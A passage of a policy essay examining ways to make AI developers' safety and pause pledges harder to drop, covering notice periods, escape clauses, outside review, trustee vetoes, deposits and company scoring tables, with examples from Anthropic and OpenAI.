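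Securities law also covers investors' financial losses, not harm to public safety. Shareholders can recover money when the truth comes out and the share price falls. But if a company drops a promise to pause, its shares might well rise, leaving investors with nothing to recover even if everyone else is less safe.

### The antitrust risk in joint pledges

A pledge that rivals make together removes much of the fear of falling behind, but it can break US antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses.

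Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. This will be hard to prove, because executives can separately say similar things without agreeing to anything. A signed promise to pause together would give the plaintiffs written evidence of an agreement.

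A joint promise to test models or share warnings carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause, since it doesn't directly limit what companies make or sell. The White House accord, which four leading developers signed 11 days after the suit, consists mostly of such promises. Companies would want a law or the government's permission for anything stronger. Dario Amodei had already asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

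### Escape clauses and notice periods

METR's original escape clause required a company to warn its staff, its board and the authorities. A stricter clause would require the chief executive to state publicly, before training continued, which danger the company couldn't rule out and which competitor's conduct had led it to continue.

If Anthropic's pause pledge had included this clause, and the company had had no other way to loosen the pledge, it would have stayed in force in February 2026, because no model had triggered a pause and Anthropic would have had nothing to declare. The first serious test would probably have come on 10 November, when Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research. Nine days before its shares began trading, the company might then have had to choose between pausing and declaring that it was training models it couldn't show to be safe. Even the declaration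 would have warned the public far more clearly than a passage in a securities filing.

The test might not have come then, because Anthropic had reworded the threshold since February. The clause would also have given Anthropic more reason not to find that it had crossed a threshold, so someone outside the company would have to decide whether it had. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report suggests that an outsider could do this.

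A notice period would keep a pledge in force for a fixed time after the company announced plans to loosen it. With 180 days' notice, Anthropic's pause pledge would have lasted until 23 August 2026. People with job offers could have decided whether to accept them while the pledge still applied, and legislators could have tried to replace it with a law. But the notice period might not have changed what Anthropic built, and it would have ended 11 weeks before the company announced that it had met the research threshold.

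With a year's notice, the pledge would still have applied in November. If the old threshold had been met, Anthropic would have had to pause, use its existing escape clause or openly break the pledge.

So a notice period should be at least as long as the company thinks it has before the promise falls due. For Anthropic in February, that suggests about two years. That is a very long time in AI, and a company could be stuck with a rule that turned out to be harmful. This is a good reason to combine a long notice period with the escape clause, which lets a company leave early if it says publicly why.

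The notice rule should apply only to loosening, so that a company can tighten its safeguards at once. It should also apply to the rule itself, or the board could delete that first. And a notice should expire if the company doesn't act on it, or a company could give notice on the first day in case it ever wanted to leave.

### Outside review, vetoes and deposits

Anthropic already has an outside party check each year whether it has followed its main procedural commitments, as Williams and Freund note. That check can establish whether a report came out on time, but not whether it was right. To enforce a pause pledge, a reviewer would need access to test results and the authority to decide whether the company had met the condition for pausing. The reviewer would also need some protection from dismissal, since the company could otherwise look for a more agreeable one.

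A company could also give someone else a veto over changes. If Anthropic's board had needed the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to loosen a pledge, and not just its advice, the company would have had to persuade people who did not run the business. The trustees might have agreed with Karnofsky's arguments, but they could have asked for something in return, such as a longer notice period.

OpenAI has made some promises that it can't cancel on its own. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Bonta can enforce it, unlike most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which nobody outside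 the company can enforce. The agreement didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack the following summer, so making a promise enforceable isn't always enough.

A company could also place a deposit with an independent trustee, who would give the money to safety research if the company dropped its pledge. In the earlier invented example, keeping the promise would cost $1 billion and dropping it would cost $300 million in lost goodwill. A deposit of just over $100 million would deter a company from making a promise it already planned to break. But keeping the promise would be cheaper than dropping it only if the deposit exceeded $700 million.

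For the largest developers, the real figures would run to many billions. If the deposit were made in shares, its value would at least grow with the company. No leading developer appears to have tried this, and directors might reasonably object that the company would lose the money even if it had good reason to change the pledge.

### Scoring companies without discouraging promises

Critics can also make pledges harder to drop by publicizing every reversal. In an online discussion of Anthropic's changes, one person proposed a watchdog with a "wall of shame". Zach Stein-Perlman, who was already tracking AI companies' safety commitments, objected that a company can stay off such a list by promising nothing, or nothing that anyone could check. Yet a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none.

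The person who had proposed the wall then suggested a table with a row for each thing companies should do. Each company's cell would be green if it did the thing, orange if it had only promised to, and black if it had not promised. The table would therefore also count against companies that never made a pledge.

An invented example with ten practices shows the difference. In the color score, a company gets two points for each practice it follows and one for each it has only promised. The last column gives no points for overdue promises and assumes that all the promises are overdue.

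| Company | Promises made | Practices followed | Promises broken | Color score | Score without overdue promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 10 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Silent | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Insincere | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A wall of shame would rank Ambitious below Cautious, even though Ambitious follows more than three times as many good practices. The color table corrects this, but it gives Insincere the same score as Silent, which promised nothing and follows half the practices. If points for a promise expire when it falls due, Insincere drops to zero, Ambitious still ranks first, and no company scores lower for having made a promise.

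Insincere would still have kept its ten points until its promises came due. To discourage that, a scorer could give less credit for new promises from companies that broke old ones. Ambitious kept seven of its ten promises, so its next one might earn 0.7 points, while Insincere's would earn nothing. A company that openly withdrew a pledge and gave good reasons should lose less credit than one that secretly broke its pledge.

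Stein-Perlman agreed that the table would be progress, but said that nearly all commitments are too vague and too different to compare, and that statements about the future are easy to make. He worried more about companies that follow weak policies and are still unsafe than about clear violations, and wanted outsiders to focus on things other than commitments.

Scoring a company's conduct is sensible for testing, security and anything else the company can do now. It doesn't work for a pause pledge, because there is no conduct to score until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger the pause. Outsiders can still score the pledge's terms: who decides that the condition has been met, how much notice the company must give before loosening the pledge, and what the company would lose by dropping it.
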